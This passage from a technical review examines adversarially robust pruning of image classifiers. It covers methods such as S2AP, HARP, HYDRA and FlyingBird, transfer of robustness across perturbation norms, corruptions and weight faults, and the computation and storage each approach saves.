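Here w is the frozen weights, and M(s, k) is the mask that keeps the k highest scores. L̂ is the loss on adversarial examples, and z is a perturbation to the scores, limited in each layer l to a small fraction γ of the size of that layer's scores. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, γ is 0.001. At every step, the method attacks the images, moves the scores in the direction that raises the robust loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original scores. The method therefore solves one min-max problem on top of another, attacking both the images and the mask.

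Piras, Zhao and colleagues added S2AP to HARP and HYDRA. The ResNet18 scores on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, without and with S2AP, were:

| Method | 80% sparsity | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 48.86 → 50.10 | 49.47 → 50.34 | 48.29 → 49.50 | 42.24 → 42.98 |
| HYDRA | 47.55 → 48.30 | 46.76 → 47.27 | 42.95 → 44.21 | 36.10 → 37.24 |

The gains are between 0.5 and 1.3 points. For HARP they are larger than the reported standard deviations, but for HYDRA they are mostly about the same size or smaller. The results on SVHN were erratic. With a WideResNet, S2AP raised HYDRA's score by 11.19 points at 99% sparsity and lowered it by 5.10 points at 95%.

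S2AP also changes the fine-tuning, so it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from a better mask. It perturbs the surviving weights in a similar way, which earlier work had already found to improve adversarial training. Before fine-tuning, the S2AP mask for HARP on ResNet18 was better than the original at three sparsities and worse at 95%, with no difference above 0.87 points. Fine-tuning the original masks with the same weight perturbation would separate the two effects.

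Reruns of the same method can also differ by more than the gain from S2AP. HARP on ResNet18 at 90% sparsity scored 45.40% in the benchmark and 49.47% in the S2AP experiments, although the models being pruned were almost equally robust. At 99% sparsity, the benchmark score was instead 3.26 points higher.

### How much the last adversarial stage adds

The scores before fine-tuning also show what fine-tuning, the third step of these methods, contributes. The table gives HARP's AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 without S2AP, for the mask alone and after 100 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning.

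| Network | Dense parent | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 49.36 | 49.42 → 49.47 | 40.99 → 42.24 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 50.12 | 50.56 → 50.52 | 38.89 → 44.68 |
| VGG16 | 45.09 | 41.69 → 45.53 | 24.22 → 41.38 |

At 90% sparsity, two of the three networks were as robust as their parents as soon as HARP had found the mask, and fine-tuning did not measurably improve their robustness. This is the best evidence here that pruning can replace the adversarial fine-tuning that usually follows it. The parent still needs adversarial training, and the mask search still uses adversarial examples in every batch. The results don't include clean accuracy before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could still improve accuracy on ordinary images.

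At 99% sparsity, updating the weights matters much more. Before fine-tuning, VGG16 had 36.41% robust accuracy with S2AP's mask and 24.22% with HARP's. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced this 12-point difference to less than one point.

### Pruned networks and their parents

On ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, every method in the benchmark that starts from a dense parent produced a network less robust than that parent. At 90% sparsity, the drop in robustness ranged from 0.74 points for RADMM to 4.13 for PwoA. On other networks or datasets, some pruned networks were more robust than their parents. HYDRA's VGG16 gained about one point on CIFAR-10, and HARP's ResNet18 gained over three on SVHN. With S2AP, HARP's WideResNet-28-4 at 90% sparsity scored 51.83% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.12% for its parent.

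These gains don't show that removing weights made the networks more robust. A network pruned by HYDRA or HARP has had up to 120 more epochs of adversarial optimisation than its dense parent, and S2AP also adds a different kind of fine-tuning. A fair comparison would give the parent the same extra training.

Nearly all the methods that Piras and colleagues surveyed use adversarial training at some stage, so the quality of that training also limits their results. The benchmark's ResNet18 parents differed by 6 points under the same attack, despite having the same architecture. Extra data can matter even more. In Sehwag and colleagues' experiments, a dense VGG16 trained by Mądry and colleagues' method had 44.2% robust accuracy under PGD. One trained with a newer method and extra unlabelled images had 51.9%, and a WideResNet-28-4 trained that way had 57.2%. The benchmark left out HYDRA's extra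 data for a fair comparison, so its scores of 40% to 50% describe fairly small networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. At moderate sparsity, training the parent with a better recipe can add more robustness than switching from HYDRA to HARP or adding S2AP.

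## What carries over to other kinds of perturbation?

Most of the robust accuracies so far are for L∞ attacks, usually with a budget of 8/255. But an attacker may use another norm or a larger budget, a camera may add noise, and a faulty chip may change the weights instead of the image. A network that resists one of these perturbations may not resist the others.

### Why robustness in one norm need not give robustness in another

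The changes allowed by a budget form a region around the image, called a ball. An L∞ ball is a cube and an L2 ball is a sphere. With n colour values, the two fit inside each other as follows:

$$B_2(\varepsilon)\subset B_\infty(\varepsilon)\subset B_2(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$$

The smallest sphere that encloses an n-dimensional cube has √n times the radius of the largest sphere that fits inside it. This ratio is only 1.4 in two dimensions, but it is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions. The L∞ changes of up to 8/255 form a cube that contains a sphere of radius 0.031 and fits inside one of radius 1.74. A network that withstands all these changes is therefore guaranteed to withstand L2 changes only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the common L2 budget of 0.5. Conversely, a network that withstands every L2 change of up to 0.5 is guaranteed to withstand L∞ changes only up to 2.3/255.

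Two linear classifiers with the same L2 norm show how far apart the two kinds of robustness can be.

| Weights | Most that an L∞ attack of 8/255 can take off the score | Most that an L2 attack of 0.5 can take off the score |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of 1 | 96.4 | 27.7 |
| One weight of 55.4, the rest 0 | 1.7 | 27.7 |

On an image with a score of 10, the classifier with a single weight easily withstands the L∞ attack but not the L2 attack. The classifier with equal weights, on an image with a score of 50, withstands only the L2 attack. Training against L∞ attacks favours the single weight, which doesn't help against L2 attacks.

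The direct remedy is multi-norm training, which puts both balls into the inner maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\,\in\,B_\infty(\varepsilon_\infty)\,\cup\,B_2(\varepsilon_2)}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In practice, this means attacking each image once per norm and training on the example with the higher loss, which roughly doubles the computation spent on attacks. A mask search could use the same objective, but the searches by Fu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Sehwag and colleagues each targeted only one kind of perturbation.

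### L2 attacks on tickets found with L∞ attacks

Fu and colleagues used an L2 version of PGD to test their robust scratch tickets and adversarially trained dense networks, both prepared only for L∞ attacks. They concluded that the tickets overfit less to a specific norm. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results next to the L∞ AutoAttack scores for the same kinds of network.

| Network | L2 PGD, 0.50 | L2 PGD, 2.00 | L∞ AutoAttack, 8/255 |
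|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, dense | 63.61 | 39.04 | 46.39 |
| ResNet18 ticket, 5% kept | 61.11 | 42.25 | 45.75 |
| ResNet18 ticket, 10% kept | 63.61 | 42.81 | 45.30 |
| ResNet18 ticket, 20% kept | 64.43 | 42.51 | 42.55 |
| WideResNet32, dense | 63.94 | 34.66 | 49.66 |
| WideResNet32 ticket, 5% kept | 65.96 | 45.96 | 48.90 |
| WideResNet32 ticket, 10% kept | 66.93 | 43.87 | 43.91 |
| WideResNet32 ticket, 20% kept | 67.54 | 43.51 | 46.80 |

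The results for the dense networks suggest that much of the robustness from L∞ adversarial training carries over to L2 perturbations. The dense ResNet18 had a clean accuracy of 81.73% and an accuracy of 63.61% at an L2 budget of 0.50, which is sixteen times the L2 radius that L∞ robustness guarantees.

At an L2 budget of 0.50, the ResNet18 tickets were about as robust as the dense network. At 2.00, they were 3 to 4 points ahead, and the WideResNet32 ticket with 5% of the weights was 11.3 points ahead of its dense network. Part of that 11.3-point lead comes from the dense WideResNet32 doing unusually badly. It was less robust than the dense ResNet18 at 2.00, although it was more robust in L∞.

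Comparing the L2 and L∞ budgets gives a way to check this attack. An L2 budget of 2.00 allows every L∞ change up to 9.2/255, as well as many changes that the L∞ budget does not allow, such as raising four colour values from 0 to 255. A good L2 attack at 2.00 should therefore lower accuracy well below the L∞ score at 8/255. On two of the tickets, the L2 score was only 0.04 points lower. The L2 attack evidently missed many adversarial examples on these tickets, or found few beyond those that AutoAttack's L∞ attacks could already find.

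On the dense networks, the L2 score was 7 and 15 points below the L∞ score. The tickets may be more robust in L2, or the attack may work less well on them. These figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Increasing the attack's budget also had less effect at the high end. The dense ResNet18 lost about 19 points per unit of budget between 0.50 and 1.71, but only about 6 per unit between 1.71 and 2.00. Too few steps, or steps that are too small, could cause this. The paper's attack settings include neither the number of steps nor the step size for L2 PGD.

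Fu and colleagues ran a second L2 attack, Carlini-Wagner, which gave a different ranking. The dense WideResNet32 scored 57.13% and its 5% ticket 55.58%. Of the twelve tickets they tested this way, only one beat its dense network, by 0.25 points. This attack was weak too. Instead of a fixed budget, it uses a constant to balance the perturbation's length against success. A thorough search would try many constants and eventually fool the network on nearly every image, but this attack used a single starting constant and 100 iterations, and it failed on about half.

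Neither test is strong enough to establish that tickets transfer better to L2. The L2 version of AutoAttack would be a much better test.

### A certified sub-network in an adversarially trained parent

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of weak attacks because it gives a certificate. The classifier makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Moving the original image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one. If one class wins by a large majority, a small move can't change the result. The certified L2 radius is

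$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Sehwag and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image, and certified an L2 radius of 110/255, or 0.43. That radius requires p to be at least 95.8%. Because they estimated p with 99.9% confidence, the class must win about 96.4% of the votes. The L2 radius covers L∞ changes up to 1.98/255, which is why they used it as a stand-in for 2/255.

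These settings can't certify a radius close to 8/255. Even if all 10,000 copies were classified the same way, the certified radius would be only about 0.80, or 3.7/255 in L∞.

In the experiment on hidden sub-networks described earlier, Sehwag and colleagues also searched each VGG16 parent for the half of its weights that gave the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| How the parent was trained | Certified accuracy of the sub-network |
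|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 53.0% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 63.6% |
| Randomised smoothing | 60.7% |

The best sub-network came from the parent trained for a different norm and kind of robustness. It also beat the full parent trained for smoothing, which had 61.1% certified accuracy. On SVHN, a sub-network of an adversarially trained parent had 61.3%, compared with 60.1% for a full network trained for smoothing. The leads are small and the results don't include variation between runs, but the pattern holds on both datasets.

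However, the L∞ robustness did not transfer by itself. The search that found the certified sub-network used the smoothing objective, and a different search in the same parent found the sub-network with 51.4% accuracy under L∞ PGD. Sehwag and colleagues did not report the certified sub-network's L∞ accuracy or the L∞ sub-network's certified accuracy. The results show that an adversarially trained network is a good place to search for L2 robustness, but not that one mask gives both L2 and L∞ robustness.

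The 53.0% result from an ordinary parent is relevant to the stricter claim that a method can do without adversarial examples, because smoothing trains on random noise and neither the parent nor the search needed an attack. But the robustness did not come from pruning, since training all the weights with noise gave a higher 61.1%. The certificate also covers only a small perturbation budget and requires thousands of passes through the network for each image.

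Pruning can also preserve certificates computed directly from the weights. CROWN-IBP is a training method that tracks the range of values each unit could take under any allowed change to the input. With this method, using HYDRA to delete 90% of the weights raised certified accuracy at an L∞ budget of 2/255 by 0.9 to 1.8 points in three of four pairings of a small network with a dataset, and lowered it by 0.2 in the fourth. This is likely because the ranges grow with the absolute size of the weights, so removing weights can narrow the ranges.

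### Larger and smaller L∞ budgets

Changing only the budget is a milder test of transfer. Piras and colleagues found that the best-performing method on CIFAR-10 changes from HARP to FlyingBird to HYDRA as the L∞ budget grows. They tuned their minimum-norm attack for each pruned network on 2,048 images, then used the best settings on the remaining test images.

Clean accuracy helps explain this order, since it is each network's accuracy at a budget of zero.

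| Method, ResNet18 at 90% sparsity | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 83.38 | 45.40 | 37.98 |
| FlyingBird | 80.69 | 46.49 | 34.20 |
| HYDRA | 76.74 | 43.34 | 33.40 |

HARP starts highest but loses the most, while HYDRA starts lowest and loses the least. Someone who expects stronger or weaker attacks could therefore be wrong to choose a method by its score at 8/255. The masks may not have caused the difference, because the three methods also use different forms of adversarial training.

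### Noise, blur and other natural corruptions

CIFAR-10-C is a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. Early results for pruning were poor. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Hooker and colleagues in which pruning a ResNet-50 during training reduced accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images by as much as 40%, while accuracy on clean images stayed high.

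Diffenderfer and colleagues suspected that the choice of pruning method was to blame. They tested six methods on five networks at sparsities from 50% to 95%, with five training runs for each combination. The results fell into three groups:

- Pruning once and fine-tuning, or pruning gradually during training, made networks less robust to corruption, especially at high sparsity.
- Lottery ticket methods, which repeatedly prune and retrain after resetting the weights or the learning rate, moderately improved both clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images.
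- Searching for a mask in a random network, with edge-popup or a version with binary weights, gave the largest gains on corrupted images, sometimes with slightly lower clean accuracy.

The mask searches used no adversarial examples, so in this case, choosing weights on ordinary data improved one kind of robustness. The gains at high sparsity were larger when the random network had more weights to choose from.

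Diffenderfer and colleagues then combined six sparse networks, half trained with added Gaussian noise and half with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each training image. The ensemble reached 92.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, slightly above the 92.17% of the previous best method, which used a computationally intensive form of adversarial training. Pruned networks can therefore match a method that relies on adversarial training on natural corruptions, though the augmented training images also contributed to this result.

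Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, found similar gains without starting from a dense network. Dynamic sparse training starts with a sparse network, then periodically deletes its smallest weights and adds new connections elsewhere. FlyingBird uses the same idea with adversarial examples, whereas Wu and colleagues trained without attacks.

At 50% sparsity, a ResNet34 trained this way beat its dense counterpart on 18 of 19 corruptions of CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, accuracy improved mostly on noise with a lot of high-frequency content, or patterns that change quickly from one pixel to the next. At 10% sparsity, one method improved accuracy under the most severe impulse and Gaussian noise by nearly 25% in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 20% to about 25%. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because dynamic sparsity makes a network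 rely more on low-frequency features, such as broad shapes.

A network's resistance to corruption doesn't show that it can resist an attacker, because corruptions aren't chosen to fool that particular network. For a linear classifier whose weights have an L2 norm of 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per colour value typically changes the score by only 0.1, even though the noise has an L2 norm of about 5.5. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change the score by 0.5, five times as much.

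A network can therefore become much better at handling noise while remaining just as vulnerable to perturbations in its most sensitive direction. With the mask of Sazdar and colleagues, which was also designed for unfamiliar images, the network scored below chance under PGD at 8/255. Accuracy on corrupted images is useful to someone worried about bad weather or a cheap camera, but a claim of adversarial robustness still requires testing the sparse network itself against an attack.

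### Faults in the weights

Pruned networks often run on small devices, where a damaged memory cell can change a weight. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) simulates faults that leave a weight stuck at zero. Such a fault deletes a weight as pruning does, but at random and without retraining to compensate.

They adversarially trained a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, using an L∞ budget of 0.3, and then deleted the smallest 0% to 80% of its weights. After retraining, they set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

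| Weights pruned | Clean, no faults | PGD, no faults | Clean, 40% faults | PGD, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35 ± 0.16 | 91.17 ± 0.92 | 70.41 ± 31.10 | 60.47 ± 29.54 |
| 40% | 98.32 ± 0.15 | 91.26 ± 1.27 | 93.60 ± 1.36 | 81.07 ± 4.67 |
| 80% | 98.33 ± 0.19 | 89.59 ± 1.28 | 72.36 ± 16.96 | 54.82 ± 17.83 |

Pruning did not clearly make the network more sensitive to faults. The network with 40% of its weights pruned did 23 points better than the unpruned one, but this difference could be chance, since a standard deviation of 31 points over five runs gives a standard error of about 14.

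Adversarial training seemed to make the network less tolerant of faults. Beyond about 20% faults, its clean accuracy fell faster than that of a network trained on ordinary images. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training carefully places the decision boundary far from the training images, and that faults then push it back towards them. They present this as a hypothesis, and one small network on MNIST is little evidence of how larger networks would behave.

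Their results also show how much careful pruning depends on retraining and on which weights it deletes. With 80% of its weights pruned, the network had 98.33% clean accuracy. When faults removed 80% of the unpruned network's weights, it had only 11.80% accuracy, close to guessing.

### Which transfers the tests support

| Prepared for | Tested on | Test | Is the transfer supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
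| L∞ attacks, by adversarial training | L2 attacks | L2 PGD | Partly; the attack may overstate it |
| L∞ attacks, by a mask search in a random network | L2 attacks, compared with a dense network | L2 PGD and Carlini-Wagner | No clear advantage; the tests disagree and both are weak |
| L∞ attacks, by adversarial training of the parent | L2 changes, after a new mask search | Randomised smoothing certificate | Yes, but only with the new search |
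| L∞ attacks at 8/255 | Other L∞ budgets | Tuned minimum-norm attack | Partly; the best method changes with the budget |
| Ordinary images, with lottery ticket methods or mask search | Natural corruptions | CIFAR-10-C | Yes |
| Ordinary images, with dynamic sparse training | Natural corruptions | CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C | Yes, mostly for high-frequency noise |
| Unfamiliar kinds of picture, with a domain-aware mask | L∞ attacks | PGD | Not at 8/255; unclear at smaller budgets |
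| L∞ attacks, by adversarial training | Weights stuck at zero | Simulated faults on MNIST | No; sensitivity seemed to increase |

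## How much computation does each route save?

A method can save computation during training, save it each time the finished network runs, or reduce the storage the network needs, but one saving doesn't guarantee the others. For example, HYDRA produces a much smaller network, but training it takes longer than training an ordinary robust network. Adversarial fine-tuning shortens training but doesn't make the network smaller.

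### Counting passes through the network

Most of the computation in training goes to forward-backward passes, in which the network processes images and then computes gradients. An ordinary epoch makes one pass per image, which we count as 1 unit of computation. PGD-7 makes seven more passes per image to construct the adversarial examples, so an adversarial epoch takes 8 units. Jian and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both give a range that includes this figure, with adversarial training taking 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training.

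The counts below are illustrative. They assume PGD-7 and networks of equal size throughout.

| Route | Epochs | Cost from scratch | Cost if the starting network exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial training | 100 adversarial | 800 | – |
| Ordinary training, then adversarial fine-tuning | 100 ordinary, 10 adversarial | 180 | 80 |
| Mask search in a random network | 100 adversarial | 800 | – |
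| Mask search in a normally trained network | 100 ordinary, 20 adversarial | 260 | 160 |
| HYDRA | 220 adversarial | 1,760 | 960 |
| PwoA | 100 adversarial, 150 ordinary | 1,000 | 200 |

PwoA's 150 ordinary epochs take about as much computation as 200 because the parent network also runs a forward pass on every image, which takes about a third as much computation as a forward and backward pass together.

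Searching for a mask in a random network saves no training computation. The CIFAR-10 search by Fu and colleagues ran for 160 epochs, which would take as much computation as 1,280 epochs of standard training. Sparsity doesn't reduce this much, because the search also computes gradients for the scores of deleted weights. On ImageNet, Fu and colleagues compared a ticket from a ResNet101 with a trained ResNet18. A pass through the full ResNet101 takes roughly four times as many operations as a pass through the ResNet18, so finding the ticket would take much more computation than training the ResNet18 for the same number of epochs.

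Even when the robust parent is already trained, HYDRA takes 960 units of computation, more than training a new robust network from scratch. Most of this goes to the last 100 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, HARP's masks at 90% sparsity were as robust as the parent on two of three networks. Stopping after a 20-epoch search would reduce the computation from 960 units to 160, although clean accuracy might fall.

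Inheriting robustness saves computation when one parent supplies several networks. With PwoA, producing n pruned networks takes 800 + 200n units of computation, compared with 800n for training each one adversarially. PwoA takes more computation for one network (1,000 units against 800), but less for two (1,200 against 1,600) and for ten (2,800 against 8,000).

### Measured times

Sehwag and colleagues estimated that HYDRA takes 1.1 times as much computation as magnitude pruning with the same adversarial training before and after. They also estimated that pruning with ADMM takes five times as long as HYDRA in the pruning step and 1.36 times as long overall. The overall ratios match the total numbers of epochs, which are 220 for HYDRA, 200 for magnitude pruning and 300 for the ADMM method.

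Measured times can give a different order. Jian and colleagues pruned a robust Wide ResNet to 75% sparsity on CIFAR-10 with three methods, using adversarial examples for a fifth of the images. On one V100 graphics processor, ADMM took 12.01 hours for 150 epochs, PwoA took 17.06 hours, and HYDRA took 18.77 hours for 120 epochs. HYDRA's epochs were about twice as long as ADMM's, probably because it was set up with TRADES, which processes both clean and adversarial versions of an image.

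Jian and colleagues' main claim is that HYDRA and the ADMM method need four to seven times as much training time as PwoA to reach the same robustness. They trained those two methods with a growing share of adversarial examples and compared them with PwoA, which used none. On CIFAR-100, neither method ever matched PwoA. These times exclude the adversarial training of the parent network, which all three methods need.

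PwoA's advantage over APD, the earlier distillation method, was much smaller. On a ResNet18, PwoA took 45 seconds per epoch, against an estimated 148 seconds for APD. But PwoA ran for 150 epochs and APD for only 60, so PwoA took 1.88 hours in total and APD took 2.46, a saving of 24%.

Thorsteinsson and colleagues give times for the route that needs the least computation in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training took about 118 minutes and adversarial fine-tuning about 14. They estimated about 10 minutes for fine-tuning a compressed network. Of the 108 minutes saved, 104 come from running fewer adversarial epochs (three instead of 20) and 4 from compression.

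The 14 minutes don't include the ordinary training that came first. An adversarial epoch with 20-step PGD takes 21 passes, so 20 ordinary epochs should take about a twenty-first of the 118 minutes, or 6 minutes. The whole route would then take about 20 minutes, a sixth of the time for adversarial training. However, that adversarial training produced rather weak networks. A better run would probably take longer, and three epochs of fine-tuning might not match its robustness.

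### Training a sparse network from the start

Pruning can reduce the computation needed for adversarial training only if it removes weights before most of the adversarial epochs. The original lottery ticket procedure doesn't allow this, because it first trains the dense network to find which weights to keep. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that finding tickets before training has not become practical despite considerable effort.

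Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, tried two ways around the problem. RobustBird looks for the ticket early in a run of ordinary training:

1. After every epoch, it makes a mask that deletes the smallest weights, without applying it.
2. It measures the share of entries that differ from the previous epoch's mask.
3. When this share has stayed below 0.1 for several epochs, it accepts the mask.
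4. It resets the surviving weights to their initial values and trains them adversarially for 200 epochs.

For example, if a mask covers ten weights and one kept weight swaps with a deleted one, two of the ten entries differ. The share is 0.2, so the search continues.

RobustBird's mask search uses no adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100, masks from ordinary training led to slightly higher robust accuracy than masks from PGD or single-step adversarial training, at both 90% and 95% sparsity. RobustBird still belongs under meaning (d) because its weights go through a full adversarial training run.

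FlyingBird has no preliminary stage. It starts adversarial training with a random sparse mask, and every 2,000 batches it deletes the smallest weights and restores an equal number of deleted ones, choosing those with the largest gradients. The share it exchanges starts at 50% and shrinks during training. A variant, FlyingBird+, also changes the total number of weights. It deletes more when the gap between robust accuracy on training and validation images keeps growing, and restores more when the validation loss stops improving.

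The table gives results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with computation as a percentage of the dense network's. "Best" is robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at the checkpoint that did best on validation images, and "final" is the same measure after the last epoch.

| Method | Sparsity | Training operations | Operations in use | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 0% | 100 | 100 | 51.10 | 43.61 |
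| Magnitude pruning after adversarial training | 80% | 125 | 25 | 50.16 | 45.02 |
| RobustBird | 80% | 27 | 25 | 50.18 | 46.10 |
| FlyingBird | 80% | 31 | 31 | 51.62 | 46.37 |
| FlyingBird+ | 80% | 16 | 16 | 51.70 | 47.51 |
| FlyingBird | 90% | 18 | 18 | 50.97 | 48.10 |
| FlyingBird+ | 90% | 9 | 9 | 50.88 | 49.27 |
| Smaller dense network | as many weights as at 80% | 9 | 9 | 49.04 | 44.18 |

FlyingBird at 80% sparsity was as robust as the dense network but used less than a third of the training operations. However, Chen and colleagues calculated these operation counts and did not measure training time. The dense network's total is exactly its operations per image multiplied by 200 epochs, 45,000 images, 11 passes for ten-step PGD, and a factor of three for the forward and backward parts of each pass.

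By the same arithmetic, RobustBird's total includes about 50 epochs of ordinary training, more than the "few epochs" the paper describes. These epochs add only about 2% of the computation needed for dense adversarial training, because an ordinary epoch takes much less computation than an adversarial one.

The calculation seems to understate the training computation for FlyingBird+. The network starts at the same size as FlyingBird's and shrinks during training, but its training total matches that of a network that was the smaller size from the start. If the operations in use describe the finished network, the true training computation at 80% initial sparsity should be between 16% and 31%. The 87.83% saving highlighted in the abstract is also for FlyingBird+ at 80% initial sparsity. It comes from a VGG16 on CIFAR-100, although the abstract attributes it to a ResNet18, which saved 86.9%.

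### Robust overfitting

The difference between the best and final columns measures robust overfitting, which Jeddi and colleagues observed when further adversarial training kept raising robustness on training images but lowered it on new ones. The dense network lost 7.49 points after its peak, while FlyingBird+ lost 4.19 points at 80% sparsity and 1.61 at 90%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the drop shrank from 5.08 points to 1.25 at 80% sparsity.

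Sparsity also narrowed the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images, from 38.82 points to 23.89 for FlyingBird+ at 80% sparsity on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues offer two reasons for these effects: a sparse network has less capacity to memorise training images, and their sparse networks ended up in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights change the loss less.

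Early stopping greatly reduces the need for this benefit. The dense network's best robust accuracy was 51.10%, higher than the final accuracy of any sparse network in the table and within a percentage point of the best FlyingBird results. Selecting the best checkpoint requires only a validation set and some adversarial attacks on it.

Stopping early also saves computation. The learning rate first drops at epoch 100 of 200, and Jeddi and colleagues found that robustness began to fall around such a drop. If the dense network's robustness peaks soon after epoch 100, stopping there would save nearly half of its training. A fair estimate of what sparsity saves should therefore use a dense run that stops early as the baseline.

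### Making adversarial training itself faster

Another way to save computation is to keep all the weights and make the attack faster to compute. According to Chen and colleagues, Free Adversarial Training, by Shafahi and colleagues (2019), does this by reusing gradients. One backward pass can give the gradients for both the weights and the image. PGD training uses only the image gradient while it constructs an adversarial example, whereas the free method updates both the weights and the perturbation after every pass. It repeats this several times on each batch and trains for proportionally fewer epochs. With eight repeats and an eighth of the epochs, a run that would take 800 units of computation with PGD-7 takes 100, the same as ordinary training.

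Fast adversarial training, by Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), takes a single gradient step from a random starting point. An epoch takes 2 units of computation instead of 8, so 100 epochs take 200.

Single-step training of a dense network is a strong rival to sparse training. Over 200 epochs, it needs 400 passes per image, while ten-step PGD needs 2,200. It therefore uses 18% of the computation of ten-step PGD, the same as FlyingBird at 90% sparsity, and it doesn't depend on hardware that can exploit scattered zeros.

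The main danger is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step examples suddenly loses almost all resistance to PGD but still resists the single-step attack. Robust overfitting, by contrast, develops gradually and mainly affects new images.

A simplified case with one colour value shows how this can happen. Suppose the attack may raise the value by up to 8 steps, and the loss changes as follows:

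| Change to the value | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

A single step of size 8 goes straight from 0 to 8, where the loss is only 0.3, so training on that point corrects little. PGD with steps of 2 reaches 4, where the loss is 3.0. The network has become robust where the single-step attack lands but not in between. A random starting point makes some attacks land elsewhere, which makes this failure less likely but doesn't rule it out. One precaution that takes little computation is to run PGD on a few hundred images after every epoch and return to an earlier version of the network if accuracy collapses.

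Mask searches can also save computation by using single-step attacks. On CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues found robust tickets with these attacks, both with and without a random start. A 100-epoch search would then take 200 forward-backward passes over the training set, instead of 800 with PGD-7. However, tickets found with PGD-7 were consistently more robust at the same sparsity.

Sparse networks could also be trained with attacks that need less computation. Chen and colleagues suggest using the free or fast method inside their own, but they don't report trying it. If the two savings multiplied, FlyingBird at 80% sparsity with single-step attacks would need about 6% of the operations of dense PGD-10 training. The value of this combination would depend heavily on whether sparse networks are more or less prone to catastrophic overfitting.

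### Why 80% sparsity doesn't make a network five times faster

Even the number of operations falls by less than the number of weights. FlyingBird keeps 20% of the weights at 80% sparsity but still needs 31% of the operations, because a convolutional layer uses each weight once for every position in the image. Consider two layers of a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10:

| Layer | Weights | Positions | Multiplications |
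|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 64 channels | 36,864 | 1,024 | 37.7 million |
| Late, 512 channels | 2,359,296 | 16 | 37.7 million |

The late layer has 64 times as many weights but needs the same number of multiplications. If a mask keeps 80% of the early layer and 20% of the late one, it deletes 79% of the weights in these two layers but only half of the multiplications. Masks that keep most of the small early layers therefore save a smaller share of the computation than of the weights, though they tend to be more accurate at high sparsity.

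Ordinary processors may not be able to skip multiplications by deleted weights, because they get their speed from multiplying whole blocks of neighbouring numbers at once. Suppose a processor works on blocks of 16 weights and can skip a block only if every weight in it is zero. If the deleted weights are scattered at random, it can skip 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, of blocks at 80% sparsity. That share rises to 19% at 90% sparsity and reaches 85% only at 99%.

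Software can instead store the surviving weights and their positions. But then it has to look up each position and fetch the matching input from a different place in memory, which can take longer than multiplying by zero. Jeffares and van der Schaar consider it unclear how much of the potential training savings modern hardware can deliver.

Deleting whole filters avoids the problem but usually reduces robustness more than deleting individual weights does. When Sehwag and colleagues used HYDRA to delete half the filters of a VGG16, robust accuracy fell from about 51% to 38.0%, whereas deleting 90% of the network's individual weights had lowered it by only 2.4 points. Later methods such as TwinRep reduce this loss.

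The smaller dense network in Chen and colleagues' comparison therefore deserves more attention. Its best robustness was about 2 points below the full network's, but it needed only 9% of the operations, and ordinary hardware can turn much more of that reduction into speed.

### Storing weights and masks

Deleting scattered weights saves storage more reliably than time. At 90% sparsity, the remaining weights of a VGG16 take up 6.1 MB and the mask that records their positions takes up another 1.9 MB, compared with 61 MB for the dense network. The mask therefore reduces the storage saving from tenfold to 7.6-fold.

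At 99% sparsity, it is better to list the position of each surviving weight, using three bytes per position. The weights then need 0.61 MB and the positions 0.46 MB, so the network is 57 times smaller. Sehwag and colleagues found that storing the surviving weights with 8 bits lowered clean and robust accuracy by less than half a point each. They counted this as a further fourfold compression, but it applies only to the weights. The positions still need 0.46 MB, so the total in this example falls from 1.07 MB to 0.61 MB, a factor of 1.75.

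A robust scratch ticket from a VGG16 would need little more storage than its 1.9 MB mask, because a random seed can recreate its weights. A trained network at 90% sparsity needs 8.0 MB. The advantage grows with the number of tickets. The six tickets in the R2S defence for ResNet18, which has about 11 million weights, need about 8.4 MB together, while a single dense ResNet18 needs about 45 MB.

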